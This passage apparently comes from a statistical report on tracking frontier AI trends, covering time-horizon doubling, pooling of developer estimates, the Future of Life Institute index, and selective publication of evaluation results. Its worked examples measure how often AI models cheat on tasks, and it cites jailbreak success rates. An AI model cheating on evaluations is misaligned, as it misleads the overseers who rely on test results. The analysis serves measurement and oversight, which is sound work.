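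The newest readings are often the least reliable, and they strongly influence the slope. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives an example. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. When an analyst altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to nine hours, even though the change could only improve the model's record. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the original curve too shallow. Other reasonable curves changed the estimate by a factor of about 1.5. Older models were generally less affected because METR's tasks covered their range better.

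### Where a trend starts

Doubling times also depend heavily on the first date in the series. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports three starting dates for the January revision of its task set:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in one year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
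| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The new tasks made growth look faster because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raised those for recent models. The whole-period figure didn't change, partly because METR kept the old estimates for its earliest models. The starting date makes a larger difference than the new tasks do. Using the whole series means assuming that progress in 2019 is a good guide to progress now. If the trend starts in 2024 instead, the assumption is that the pace changed around then, and there are fewer models to estimate it from.

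The long series has already misled a careful forecaster. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that the trend since 2019 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Its author, who works at METR, found their forecasts for the year much too conservative a month after making them. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. It puts the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is longer than METR's estimate for the period since 2024 and shorter than its estimate for the period since 2023. METR's own account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

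Cyber capabilities show the same pattern. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. When every long series shows a slower rate overall than in its recent part, a single straight line is probably the wrong model. A line whose slope can change would be better, but its forecasts would have wider intervals.

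### A new trend or a single jump?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has revised its trend estimate more than once. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Task length would grow 2.8-fold in a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

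AISI checked the 4.7-month estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This showed that no single model had produced the trend. But the check used only models from the same period, so it was weak evidence that later models would follow the trend. The next two models departed from it.

We also can't tell how far above the line the two models were. Only six of AISI's tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a limit on how much text it could process, so its estimated score is close to a lower limit. AISI is unsure whether the two models are an isolated break or part of a faster trend. AISI also got stronger results from a newer version of Mythos Preview than from the earlier one, so a step model that allows jumps only when a product gets a new name would miss some of them.

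A step and a steeper slope look identical until later models either return to the old slope from a higher level or keep pulling away from the old trend. METR had more data on this question when it examined Anthropic's progress from the inside. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that improvement on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models.

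Those unreleased models also matter for the shape of the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, but argues that the internal models rule this out. This is plausible, since a single jump can't explain several later models that move further and further from the old trend. But outsiders can't check the argument properly because, according to Infobae, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look like an acceleration.

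### What two dates can show

Long series like these exist mainly for capabilities. For safety behaviour, a tracker is lucky to have two comparable dates. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 adversarial prompts to models from four developers and later to a newer model from each. Half the prompts combined text with images, and human raters judged how harmful the responses were. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded:

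| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, 19% | GPT-5, 27% | +0.46 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 9% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 19% | +0.86 |
| Mistral | Pixtral 12B, 62% | Pixtral Large, 55% | −0.29 |
| Alibaba | Qwen VL Plus, 39% | Qwen Omni, 34% | −0.22 |

With this many prompts, chance alone is unlikely to explain the changes for OpenAI and Anthropic. For OpenAI, the margin of error on the eight-point rise is about four points if each prompt counts once. The size of the rise is less certain than that margin suggests, because the paper gives conflicting figures for the earlier models. In its appendix, which is the source of these rates, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 9% of the time with images and 30% with text alone, but the main text gives 6.7% and 4.3%.

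The prompts stayed the same, but different people may have rated the responses, with seventeen raters for the earlier ones and twelve for the later ones. If the second group were stricter by 0.46 in log-odds, OpenAI's rise would disappear and the improvements by Mistral and Alibaba would be larger than they look. Such a difference would shift the results for all four developers together, so it can't explain why two got worse while two got better. The contrast between developers is therefore more reliable than any one developer's change.

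The newer GPT and Claude models refused outright much less often than their predecessors. Ford and colleagues counted refusals as harmless, so part of the rise may have occurred because the newer models answered more prompts and so had more chances to give a harmful answer. Mistral's comparison has a different problem, since Pixtral Large is much bigger than Pixtral 12B as well as newer.

Even without these problems, results from two dates can show only that one model did better or worse than another. They can't show a trend, because a straight line fits any two points exactly and leaves no error to judge the fit by. For Anthropic's next model, a straight line in log-odds predicts an attack success rate of about 36%, and a random walk predicts 19%. A third round with the same prompts and some of the same raters would be the first chance to see which forecast was closer.

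## Combining developers and indicators

Developer C has only one reading, from a test of 20 tasks, so a tracker can't fit a trend and can barely estimate C's cheating rate. After the correction for evaluator Y's house effect, the reading is 7.7%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 22%. Results from other developers can narrow that range if developers tend to resemble each other. For example, if A and B both cheat on roughly 10% of tasks, extreme rates for C become less plausible.

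### Partial pooling

A tracker could estimate C from its own reading alone, or assume that all developers have the same rate and average everything. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. It estimates each developer from its own readings and from the group, weighted by how informative each is. In log-odds:

estimate = w × own reading + (1 − w) × group mean

w = between-developer variance / (between-developer variance + error variance of the reading)

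The between-developer variance measures how much the developers' true rates differ. If they differ a lot, the group mean is a poor guide to C's rate, and w is close to 1. As in the Kalman filter, a less precise reading gets less weight.

C's reading is −2.48 in log-odds, with an error variance of 0.39. The average for A and B over all their readings is −2.07, or 11.2%. The result depends on the between-developer variance:

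| Between-developer variance | Range containing about two thirds of developers | Weight of C's own reading | Estimate for C (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8–15% | 20% | 10.4% (6–17%) |
| 1.0 | 4–26% | 72% | 8.6% (3–21%) |
| No pooling | any | 100% | 7.7% (2–22%) |

If developers differ little, about four fifths of C's estimate comes from the other developers' data. The narrower interval in the top row is a real gain only if the variance of 0.1 between developers is about right. A's and B's averages suggest a variance of roughly 0.13, but with only two developers, the data are compatible with anything from almost zero to over 100. The tracker therefore needs a prior for this variance too, and the choice of prior affects C most because C has the least data.

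The date of the group mean also matters. A and B were both improving, so an average over the whole period makes them look worse than they were when Y tested C. Using their month 10 average of −2.21 instead, with a variance of 0.1, lowers C's estimate from 10.4% to 9.4%. A full tracker avoids this problem by pooling the developers' estimated states at the same date.

### When pooling is fair

Partial pooling assumes that the developers are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data, we have no reason to expect C to be better or worse than A or B. The developers can still differ in how safe they are.

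Suppose we know that C skipped the training that A and B use to discourage cheating. Their cheating rates would then be a poor guide to C's, and pooling would probably make the estimate for C too low. If C had instead done far more of this training, pooling would make the estimate too high. In both cases, the tracker should include the difference in the statistical model, so that C's estimate is pulled towards the rate expected of developers that train as C does.

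Pooling can also be unfair to one company, even though it reduces the typical error over many developers. C's estimate rises from 7.7% to 10.4% because of how its rivals' models behaved, and C can do little about it except take more tests. With a between-developer variance of 0.1, C would need a test of about 560 tasks for its own reading to get 80% of the weight. A tracker should publish the unpooled reading next to the pooled estimate, and a regulator that wants to penalise C should rely on tests of C.

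### Protecting outliers

Real cheating rates differ so much that pooling may add very little. The published Gray Swan rates for the four models mentioned above range from 0.8% to 62.8%, and their log-odds have a variance of about 6.6. With that variance, C's own reading would get 94% of the weight and its estimate would be 7.9%, almost the same as without pooling.

Pooling does more damage when the analyst assumes that developers are similar and one of them isn't. Suppose a new developer, E, cheats on 10 of 20 tasks in X's test. With a between-developer variance of 0.1, the pooled estimate is 20%, compared with a measured rate of 50%. The reading is almost four standard deviations from what the model predicts, but the formula gives it the same weight as an unsurprising one. Finding developers like E is one of the main reasons to run a safety tracker.

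A prior with heavier tails largely solves this. The usual normal distribution gives almost no probability to a developer far from the group, while a Student's t distribution allows for a few. With three degrees of freedom and the same scale, the t distribution gives E an estimate of about 39%. The estimate for C, whose reading is unremarkable, moves only from 10.4% to about 10.1%. But estimates will also stay close to extreme readings that come from faulty tests, so someone should check E's runs before publishing the figure.

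Another remedy is to pool developers only with others of the same kind. Developers that publish their models' weights could form one group and the rest another. This distinction seems to matter for company practices, since Mistral and three Chinese developers of open models took four of the last five places in the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index. Mistral replied that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to the Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*. Even if Mistral is right, grouping is useful because it compares the company with others that face the same difficulty. But splitting nine or ten developers leaves too few in each group to estimate its mean well, and the analyst has to choose the groups before looking at the readings.

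Finally, a tracker can pool developers' trends while estimating each developer's level separately. Two developers may have very different cheating rates and still improve at a similar pace because they adopt the same training methods. In the invented data, a straight line fitted to the log-odds of cheating falls by 0.055 a month for B and 0.056 for A. If we assume that they share one slope, the 95% interval for the time their odds of cheating take to halve runs from about seven months to just over four years. From A's readings alone, it ran from six months to 25 years.

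Sharing a slope is the most useful form of pooling for developers that differ as much as real ones do. It would even give C a trend. If C also improved by 0.056 a month, its rate would fall from 7.7% in month 10 to 5.4% in month 17. However, developers can share a slope for reasons unrelated to safety. If X's tasks had leaked into the training data of both A and B, the two would appear to improve together.

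### HiBayES

The UK AI Security Institute has built software for this kind of analysis. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) describes AI evaluations as a hierarchy of repeated attempts at a question, questions within a benchmark, benchmarks within a domain such as coding, and several AI models that take the same tests. The software estimates all the levels at once and pulls each estimate towards the level above it. The estimate for a benchmark with few questions therefore draws on results from other benchmarks in its domain, just as the estimate for C draws on results from A and B.

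Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, got 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions right. The average over all the questions is about 78%, because there are about five times as many reasoning questions. HiBayES instead puts the overall figure halfway between the two domains, with a wide interval. This is sensible if coding and reasoning are equally important, which is a judgement about what the overall figure should represent and can't be determined from the data.

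Luettgau and colleagues recommend HiBayES for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. They tested this on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents, with each AI model attempting every task ten times. Most tasks had success rates of 0% or 100%. A statistical model that gave each task its own success rate fit these results better than an ordinary binomial model. It may also fit data on cheating better, if an AI model always cheats on some tasks and never on others.

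But the test included 11,650 attempts, so it is good evidence that the method works with few attempts per task when there are many tasks to pool. A tracker with three developers and nine readings has far less data, so the priors matter much more. To compare two AI models, Luettgau and colleagues use a prior that puts 95% of its probability on a between-model standard deviation below 0.2 in log-odds. This hardly affects their result because each benchmark has hundreds or thousands of questions. But if a tracker used a standard deviation of 0.1 between developers, C's own reading would get less than 3% of the weight.

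The gains over simpler methods are mixed. When Luettgau and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, HiBayES and ordinary significance tests found clear differences on the same two benchmarks. HiBayES mainly added better estimates of the size of those differences. A later paper, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found a clearer gain. Hierarchical models' estimates of how much extra reasoning helped a model were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of related results. But a method that ignored the data and always reported the group mean would be perfectly stable too, so the paper's finding that hierarchical models were also less biased on question-and-answer benchmarks is better evidence in their favour.

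Analysts can also check whether pooling improves predictions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial in which beginners attempted five laboratory tasks, some with help from AI models and some with only the internet. The researchers fitted statistical models with and without pooling across tasks, compared how well each predicted results left out of the fit, and chose a pooled model. A tracker could do the same by leaving out one reading at a time and predicting it from the rest, but nine readings would seldom show clearly which model predicts better.

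Pooling is easier to justify when the question is about the whole group. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a hierarchical model to estimate whether ending evaluations early changes their results. Its main aim is to estimate one overall effect, and borrowing information between evaluations serves that aim. A claim about C alone is harder to defend when most of the evidence comes from other companies.

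### One figure for the whole industry

Journalists and policymakers often want to know whether AI as a whole is getting safer. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that averaging the same results at different levels reveals different things about an AI agent. Averaging results at different levels also reveals different things about the AI industry.

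Suppose A's cheating rate falls from 10% to 7% and B's falls from 18% to 12%. In the meantime a new developer, D, enters with a rate of 40%. A has the most capable model on both dates. It handles 70% of all use on both dates, while B's share drops from 30% to 25% and D gets the remaining 5%. Four reasonable summaries of these invented figures disagree:

| Industry figure | Before | After | What it describes |
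|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 14% | 19.7% | The average developer |
| Usage-weighted mean | 12.4% | 9.9% | How often users encounter cheating |
| Most capable model | 10% | 7% | The model at the frontier |
| Worst model | 18% | 40% | The least safe option available |

The usage-weighted mean is the best of these for cheating, because the harm depends on how often people run each model. It requires usage figures in the same unit for every developer, and it changes when users switch developers. If D's share grew to 30%, with A at 50% and B at 20%, the mean would be 17.9% even though no model had changed. That would be a real increase in the amount of cheating, but it wouldn't mean any developer had become more careless.

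Usage matters much less for safeguards against misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon can choose the model with the weakest refusals, however few people use it, so the worst model's score is more informative than any average. But a less capable model that refuses nothing may be less dangerous than a more capable one that refuses most requests, so a tracker should look for the worst safeguards among models capable enough to do harm. As with Concordia's record scores, chance makes the worst score look worse than it is, and partial pooling reduces this bias.

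### Composition effects

The plain mean rises from 14% to 19.7% although both of the original developers, A and B, improved. This is a composition effect, a change in an average caused by a change in who is included. The average for A and B alone falls from 14% to 9.5%. Their improvement lowers the mean by 4.5 points and D's entry raises it by 10.2, for a net rise of 5.7 points.

A tracker should publish both parts. The change for developers present on both dates shows whether existing developers are improving, and the effect of entry shows whether newcomers are less safe. In the next period, D has two readings and joins the matched group. Exits need the same treatment, because if D closed down, the mean would fall from 19.7% to 9.5% without any improvement by A or B.

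The same effect appears in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The table compares its overall scores for summer 2026 with the Future of Life Institute's scores from a year earlier, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0:

| Company | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | +0.18 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | +0.25 |
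| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | +0.26 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | +0.26 |
| Alibaba Cloud | not included | 0.87 | |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | −0.58 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | +0.10 |
| Mistral | not included | 0.33 | |

The average score for all companies fell from 1.40 to 1.27 between editions, but only because the later edition added Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, which both scored well below the average. For the seven companies in both editions, the average rose from 1.40 to 1.47, and six of the seven improved.

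### What goes into the index

The index is a composite score, a single number that combines many indicators. The summer 2026 edition uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside reviewers read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain grades.

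Each domain counts equally, although information sharing has ten indicators and existential safety has four. If reviewers weighted all indicators within a domain equally, one existential safety indicator would count 2.5 times as much as one information sharing indicator. Reviewers instead decide for themselves how much each indicator matters, so they can ignore a trivial one, but outsiders can't reconstruct why a grade changed.

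Equal weights also let a company offset weakness in one area with strength in another. Anthropic, for example, has a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety. A company that raised its information-sharing grade from D+ to B+ would gain about 0.33 overall, more than any company in the table gained in a year, even if its models' behavior didn't change. The average also mixes what companies publish with how they act, and the institute concedes that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Tracking the domains separately is safer, as it is with benchmarks that measure refusal and truthfulness.

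The ranking at the top hardly depends on the weights. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in every domain, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's. The institute places OpenAI slightly ahead of Anthropic on risk assessment, although both have a C+, so the order could change only if that domain dominated the total. The weights matter more lower in the ranking. Based on the letter grades, Alibaba Cloud would overtake Meta if current harms counted for about 40% of the total instead of a sixth. Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud is effectively a tie.

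The same pattern appears in *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026), which tests how another composite score's ranking of coding agents changes with different weights. When the weight of any one factor changed by ten percentage points, the top agent kept its place, but agents in the middle swapped places. With random weights near the original ones, the new rankings had a median correlation of 0.80 with the original ranking, where 1 means the same order. The median fell to 0.52 when the weights could vary much more. A tracker that publishes a composite score should run this test and report only the differences in rank that hold across the weights tested.

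### Comparing editions of the index

The institute keeps most of its indicators fixed so that readers can follow companies over time. This is better than redesigning the index each year, but the reviewers, the evidence and some indicators still change.

The panel gained one new member for summer 2026. If five reviewers grade each domain and someone a full grade stricter replaces one of them in every domain, every company's score would drop by 0.2, about as much as the typical change in the table. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't estimate each reviewer's strictness, which is a house effect. Even without a change of reviewers, we can't calculate a margin of error for the scores without knowing how much the reviewers disagreed.

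Of the 37 indicators, 35 come from the previous edition. The two new ones, on military use and serious safety incidents, are both in the current harms domain, which now has nine indicators. If all nine had equal weight, moving from an F to an A on both new indicators would raise a company's overall score by about 0.15. The effect could be larger if reviewers gave military use more weight. The institute says documented real-world harms lowered the grades of companies with otherwise strong benchmark results, so part of a drop in a company's current harms grade may come from counting things that earlier editions left out.

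Letter grades make small changes look bigger. OpenAI had a C+ in winter 2025. Its summer 2026 score of 2.28 is 0.02 below the value of a C+, and the institute gives it a C in the scorecard but a C+ in the text. DeepSeek went from an F in summer 2025 to a D in the winter and back to an F in summer 2026, although its two summer scores differ by only 0.10. DeepSeek may have improved and then got worse, but grading noise or a change in the available evidence could produce the same swing.

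Large differences in the index are still informative. The gap of more than two points between Anthropic and Mistral is far too big for one strict reviewer to explain. A stricter panel is also unlikely to explain xAI's fall, because it would have lowered the other companies' scores too, and theirs rose. Some of the fall may come from missing evidence, since xAI did not answer the survey this time. We can't tell from the index whether OpenAI's rise of 0.18 or DeepSeek's of 0.10 reflects real improvement.

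The institute could make these comparisons much more reliable with little extra work. The current reviewers could also grade a few companies on the previous edition's evidence, without seeing the old grades. The difference between the two sets of grades would show how much stricter or more lenient the panel had become. Publishing each reviewer's grades under a code instead of a name would let others estimate the margin of error. A second overall score based only on the 35 older indicators would separate changes in the companies from changes in the index.

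## Allowing for missing and selectively published readings

The Future of Life Institute had to grade xAI without its survey answers, and most trackers have larger gaps. A reading may be missing because an evaluator ran out of money, or because a developer skipped the test or ran it and didn't publish the result. The right correction depends on which of these happened.

### Why a reading is missing

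Suppose evaluator X tests developer B in month 12, but a server failure destroys the results. The failure had nothing to do with B's cheating rate, so B's other readings are still a fair sample. The estimate of B's rate becomes less precise but needs no correction. Statisticians call such data missing completely at random.

Other gaps have observable causes. For example, an evaluator may retire a test once the best models all score close to the maximum. The gap then depends on earlier scores, which the tracker already has. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks.

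Whether a reading is missing can also depend on the model's capability. Suppose five highly capable models cheat on 6% of tasks on average and five weaker ones on 14%. An evaluator tests all the capable models but only one weaker model, which cheats on 14% of tasks. The six readings average 7.3%, although the average for all ten models is 10%. Averaging within each group and then across the two groups gives the correct 10%. Such readings are called "missing at random", which is misleading because the gaps are random only among models of similar capability.

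The worst case is a reading that is missing because of its own value, which statisticians call missing not at random. Suppose a developer finds that its new model cheats on 25% of tasks and leaves the result out of the system card. Its published readings then make its models look better than they are, and no one can estimate by how much from those readings alone. To correct for this, the tracker needs outside evidence or an assumption about how a result affects its chance of being published.

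### Silence as no news

With a random walk, smoothing fills the gap between two readings with a straight line on the log-odds scale. Developer A's smoothed estimate, for example, falls steadily from 8.3% in month 9 to 7.3% in month 14. The tracker would draw the same line even if, from month 10 to month 13, A had been running a model that cheated on 25% of tasks and had published nothing about it.

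That line is reasonable only if A was equally likely to publish good and bad results. Suppose A tests a new model in month 29, a year after its last reading, with a test large enough to make sampling error negligible. The random walk puts the cheating rate at 7.0%, with the true rate equally likely to be higher or lower. If A publishes 90% of results below 7% but only 30% of those above, it is seven times as likely to withhold a bad result as a good one. If A then publishes nothing, the probability that the rate is above 7% should rise from 50% to about 88%, and the estimate should rise from 7.0% to about 8.8%. The estimate moves only a little because A's silence is evidence that the rate is above 7%, but not of how far above.

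This reasoning applies only when a reading was due. A developer that has released nothing new may have had nothing to test.

### Publishing the lowest of four results

Selective publication distorts the readings that do appear, even if every test is honest. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of tasks. Its developer runs four separate tests of the unchanged model, each with a standard error of 3 percentage points, and publishes only the lowest result. With normally distributed errors, the lowest of four results is on average 1.03 standard errors below the truth, so the published rate averages 6.9%. Running more tests makes this worse:

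| Tests run | Average published rate | How often the published 95% interval contains the true 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 95% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 95% |
| 4 | 6.9% | 90% |
| 10 | 5.4% | 78% |
| 20 | 4.4% | 60% |

If the developer published the average of its four results instead, the expected figure would be 10% and the standard error would fall to 1.5 points. The four tests can therefore improve the estimate or bias it, depending on which figure the developer publishes. The lowest of four results also varies about 30% less than a single result, so a series of such figures looks unusually consistent.

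A developer that always publishes the lowest of four test results has a roughly constant bias, which acts like a house effect and mostly cancels out of comparisons over time. Those comparisons become misleading when the practice changes. If the developer ran one test on its old model and four on its new one, cheating would seem to fall by about three points even if both models cheated equally often. Someone tracking the indicator who knows the number of tests can correct for this by using the probability distribution of the lowest result, so disclosing that number is nearly as useful as disclosing the other results.

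### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of this practice concerns capability. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and these votes determine each model's score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Meta tested another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for image tasks.

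To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The paper also simulates the benefit of private testing, but its results are inconsistent. One passage gives a benefit of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, while another gives about 50 points from 20 versions. The paper discloses that several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

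LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the effect. The company objects that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation and that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

The overlapping margins don't answer the criticism, because choosing the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result even when their margins overlap. The two copies' scores had margins of roughly 21 points either way. If these are 95% margins, the better of two identical copies would score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 21 points too high. LMArena's estimate implies that scores are only about half as noisy as this. The simulated gains are larger partly because the simulated versions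 differ in true quality. Choosing a version that really is better causes no distortion if the company then releases it.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. In its reply, it promised to mark scores as provisional when a company had tested more than ten models in parallel. The broader policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated in April, treats any score from an anonymous test as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive after release. If a model is released early on the platform, its provider must confirm in writing that the model matches the version planned for the public. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and can't stop testing a public model once testing has begun.

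Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every private score and limiting each provider to, for example, three private versions at a time. A later copy of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets providers test multiple versions, within the system's capacity, and withdraw them. Arena shares the results of anonymous tests privately with the provider. New votes dilute the bias, but Arena can remove it completely only by dropping the earlier votes. If the selected score was 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 would still leave it about 5.5 points too high.

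A developer usually finishes training with several candidate versions of a model and may choose between them partly by their cheating rates in safety tests. The chosen version's measured rate is then likely to be lower than its true rate, even if the developer publishes it in good faith. The developer can remove this bias by testing the chosen version again on new tasks and publishing only the second result.

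### What a final leaderboard leaves out

Public records often list only the current leaders, so they don't show how scores changed over time. Two developers may both have a cheating rate of 5% today, although one reached it two years ago and the other last month. *Bayesian Inference and Decision Audits for Public Archives of Frontier AI Evaluations* (Yanan Long, 2026) gives an extreme example, a constructed final table of 1,000 systems that is compatible with two different histories. In one, the best score comes within 0.05 of its ceiling after 23.03 units of time, and in the other after 75.13. Adding more systems to the final table wouldn't necessarily help, because the earlier dates would still be missing.

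Repeated snapshots can narrow down the path. If an archive records that the leaders were still far from the ceiling at time 40, that rules out the history in which they reached it at time 23. In simulations for *Bayesian Frontier-Evaluation Testing Under Repeated Top-k Reporting*, a workshop paper on the same problem, a method based on repeated snapshots got 219 of 225 yes-or-no decisions right and reconstructed the path much more accurately than the alternatives. But Long reports that a method using only the final table did equally well on the yes-or-no decision in a matched comparison, so snapshots are most useful when the timing matters. The intervals for when progress levelled off also contained the true time too rarely. A related abstract, *Frontier Inference Under Repeated Partial Reporting*, describes reliable uncertainty estimates for timing as an unsolved problem.

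Long also built a model to correct for selective reporting, but it failed four kinds of check. It didn't recover the known answers from simulated data, predict results in archives of objective benchmarks, carry over to Arena's preference votes, or give well-calibrated uncertainty estimates. Long had already fixed the criteria for these checks and rejected the model's stronger claims when it failed them. The argument that a final table can hide the timing doesn't depend on this model. A tracker should save a dated copy of every leaderboard it uses, because a statistical correction may not recover the missing history.

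### Modelling publication and setting bounds

A tracker can still include the chance of publication in its model. For each reading that was due but never appeared, it multiplies the likelihood of each possible cheating rate by one minus the probability of publication at that rate. This adjustment raised developer A's estimate from 7.0% to 8.8% in month 29.

The publication probabilities are hard to estimate. Independent evaluators can help if they test every model, including those whose developers published nothing. Suppose an outsider tests ten models and finds that five cheat rarely and five cheat often. If developers published their own results for four of the models that cheat rarely and one of those that cheat often, the estimated chances of publication are 80% and 20%. With only five models in each group, these estimates are very uncertain. Under a uniform prior, the 95% interval for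 the 20% estimate runs from about 4% to 64%. Developers may also change what they publish once they know that someone is comparing their published results with independent tests.

Worst-case bounds avoid assumptions about why results are missing. Suppose eight of ten developers publish cheating rates that average 8%, and two publish nothing. Each missing rate must be between 0% and 100%, so the average for all ten is between 6.4% and 26.4%, before allowing for sampling error. This range is too wide for most purposes, but it shows how much any narrower estimate depends on assumptions. If a maximum of 50% can be justified for the two missing rates, the upper bound falls to 16.4%.

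### How much selection would change the conclusion?

When nobody knows the publication rule, a tracker can calculate its conclusion under several and print the results side by side. Take developer A's fall from 12% to 5%. Suppose A had run the last test itself and might have chosen it from several independent tests of 100 tasks each. The table shows how often selection and chance would produce a fall at least this large if A's true rate had stayed the same:

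| Tests from which A chose the lowest result | Chance of such a fall with no real change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 4 | 11% |
| 10 | 20% |

A reader who trusts that A ran only one test can take the fall as fairly good evidence of improvement, but a reader who suspects A ran ten should not. The table makes clear that they disagree about the number of tests, but it can't establish how many A ran.

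Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, apply the same idea to leaderboards. They calculate how many private versions a company could have tested before its model's lead over a rival lost statistical support. The number depends on how similarly the versions perform, because testing identical versions on the same questions gives the company no extra chances at a high score, while testing very different ones gives it many. In their main example, choosing from 27 versions requires as large a lead as choosing from between 5 and 19 independent ones.

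Outsiders can't observe that similarity, and even the company could easily measure the wrong kind. In one family of related models, the correlation between versions was 0.90 across all questions but only 0.46 for the score that determined the ranking, because a small benchmark contributed most of that score's random variation. Yang and Chen therefore report a curve instead of a single number. For example, a lead might survive up to 17 hidden versions if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56, but fail with 27.

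On the audited leaderboard, 391 of 394 claims that a model was better than the one ranked just below it lacked statistical support, even assuming the companies had hidden nothing. One of the other three lost its support with as few as three hidden versions. Selection was therefore not the main problem. A safety tracker should likewise check first whether a difference is larger than ordinary sampling error, and only then whether selection could explain it.

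### Announcing tests in advance

Many of these corrections would be unnecessary if developers announced in advance which test they would run, on which dates, with which settings and how many times, and promised to publish every result. Medical researchers register trials for the same reason. If developer A promised readings for months 20, 23, 26 and 29 and only three appeared, everyone would know that one was missing. The tracker could ask for it or apply a worst-case bound to that one reading.

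Besides the problems of any ageing test, a fixed schedule lets a developer that knows the test and the date rehearse in private and adjust the model until the result looks good before running the official test. An independent evaluator that keeps the tasks secret and chooses the exact date can prevent most of this, but it needs money and access that the developer can't withdraw after a bad result. A reasonable compromise is to repeat a small set of tasks on every date and let the evaluator choose the rest.

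### Reporting duties in late 2026

Governments can go further and make regular reporting compulsory. California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in force since January 2026, does this for catastrophic risk from developers' internal use of their frontier models. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) explains that these summaries go to the government privately. Developers must also publish their safety frameworks and the results of catastrophic risk assessments, but can redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to describe and justify each redaction as far as protecting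 those details allows, and to keep the unredacted text for five years.

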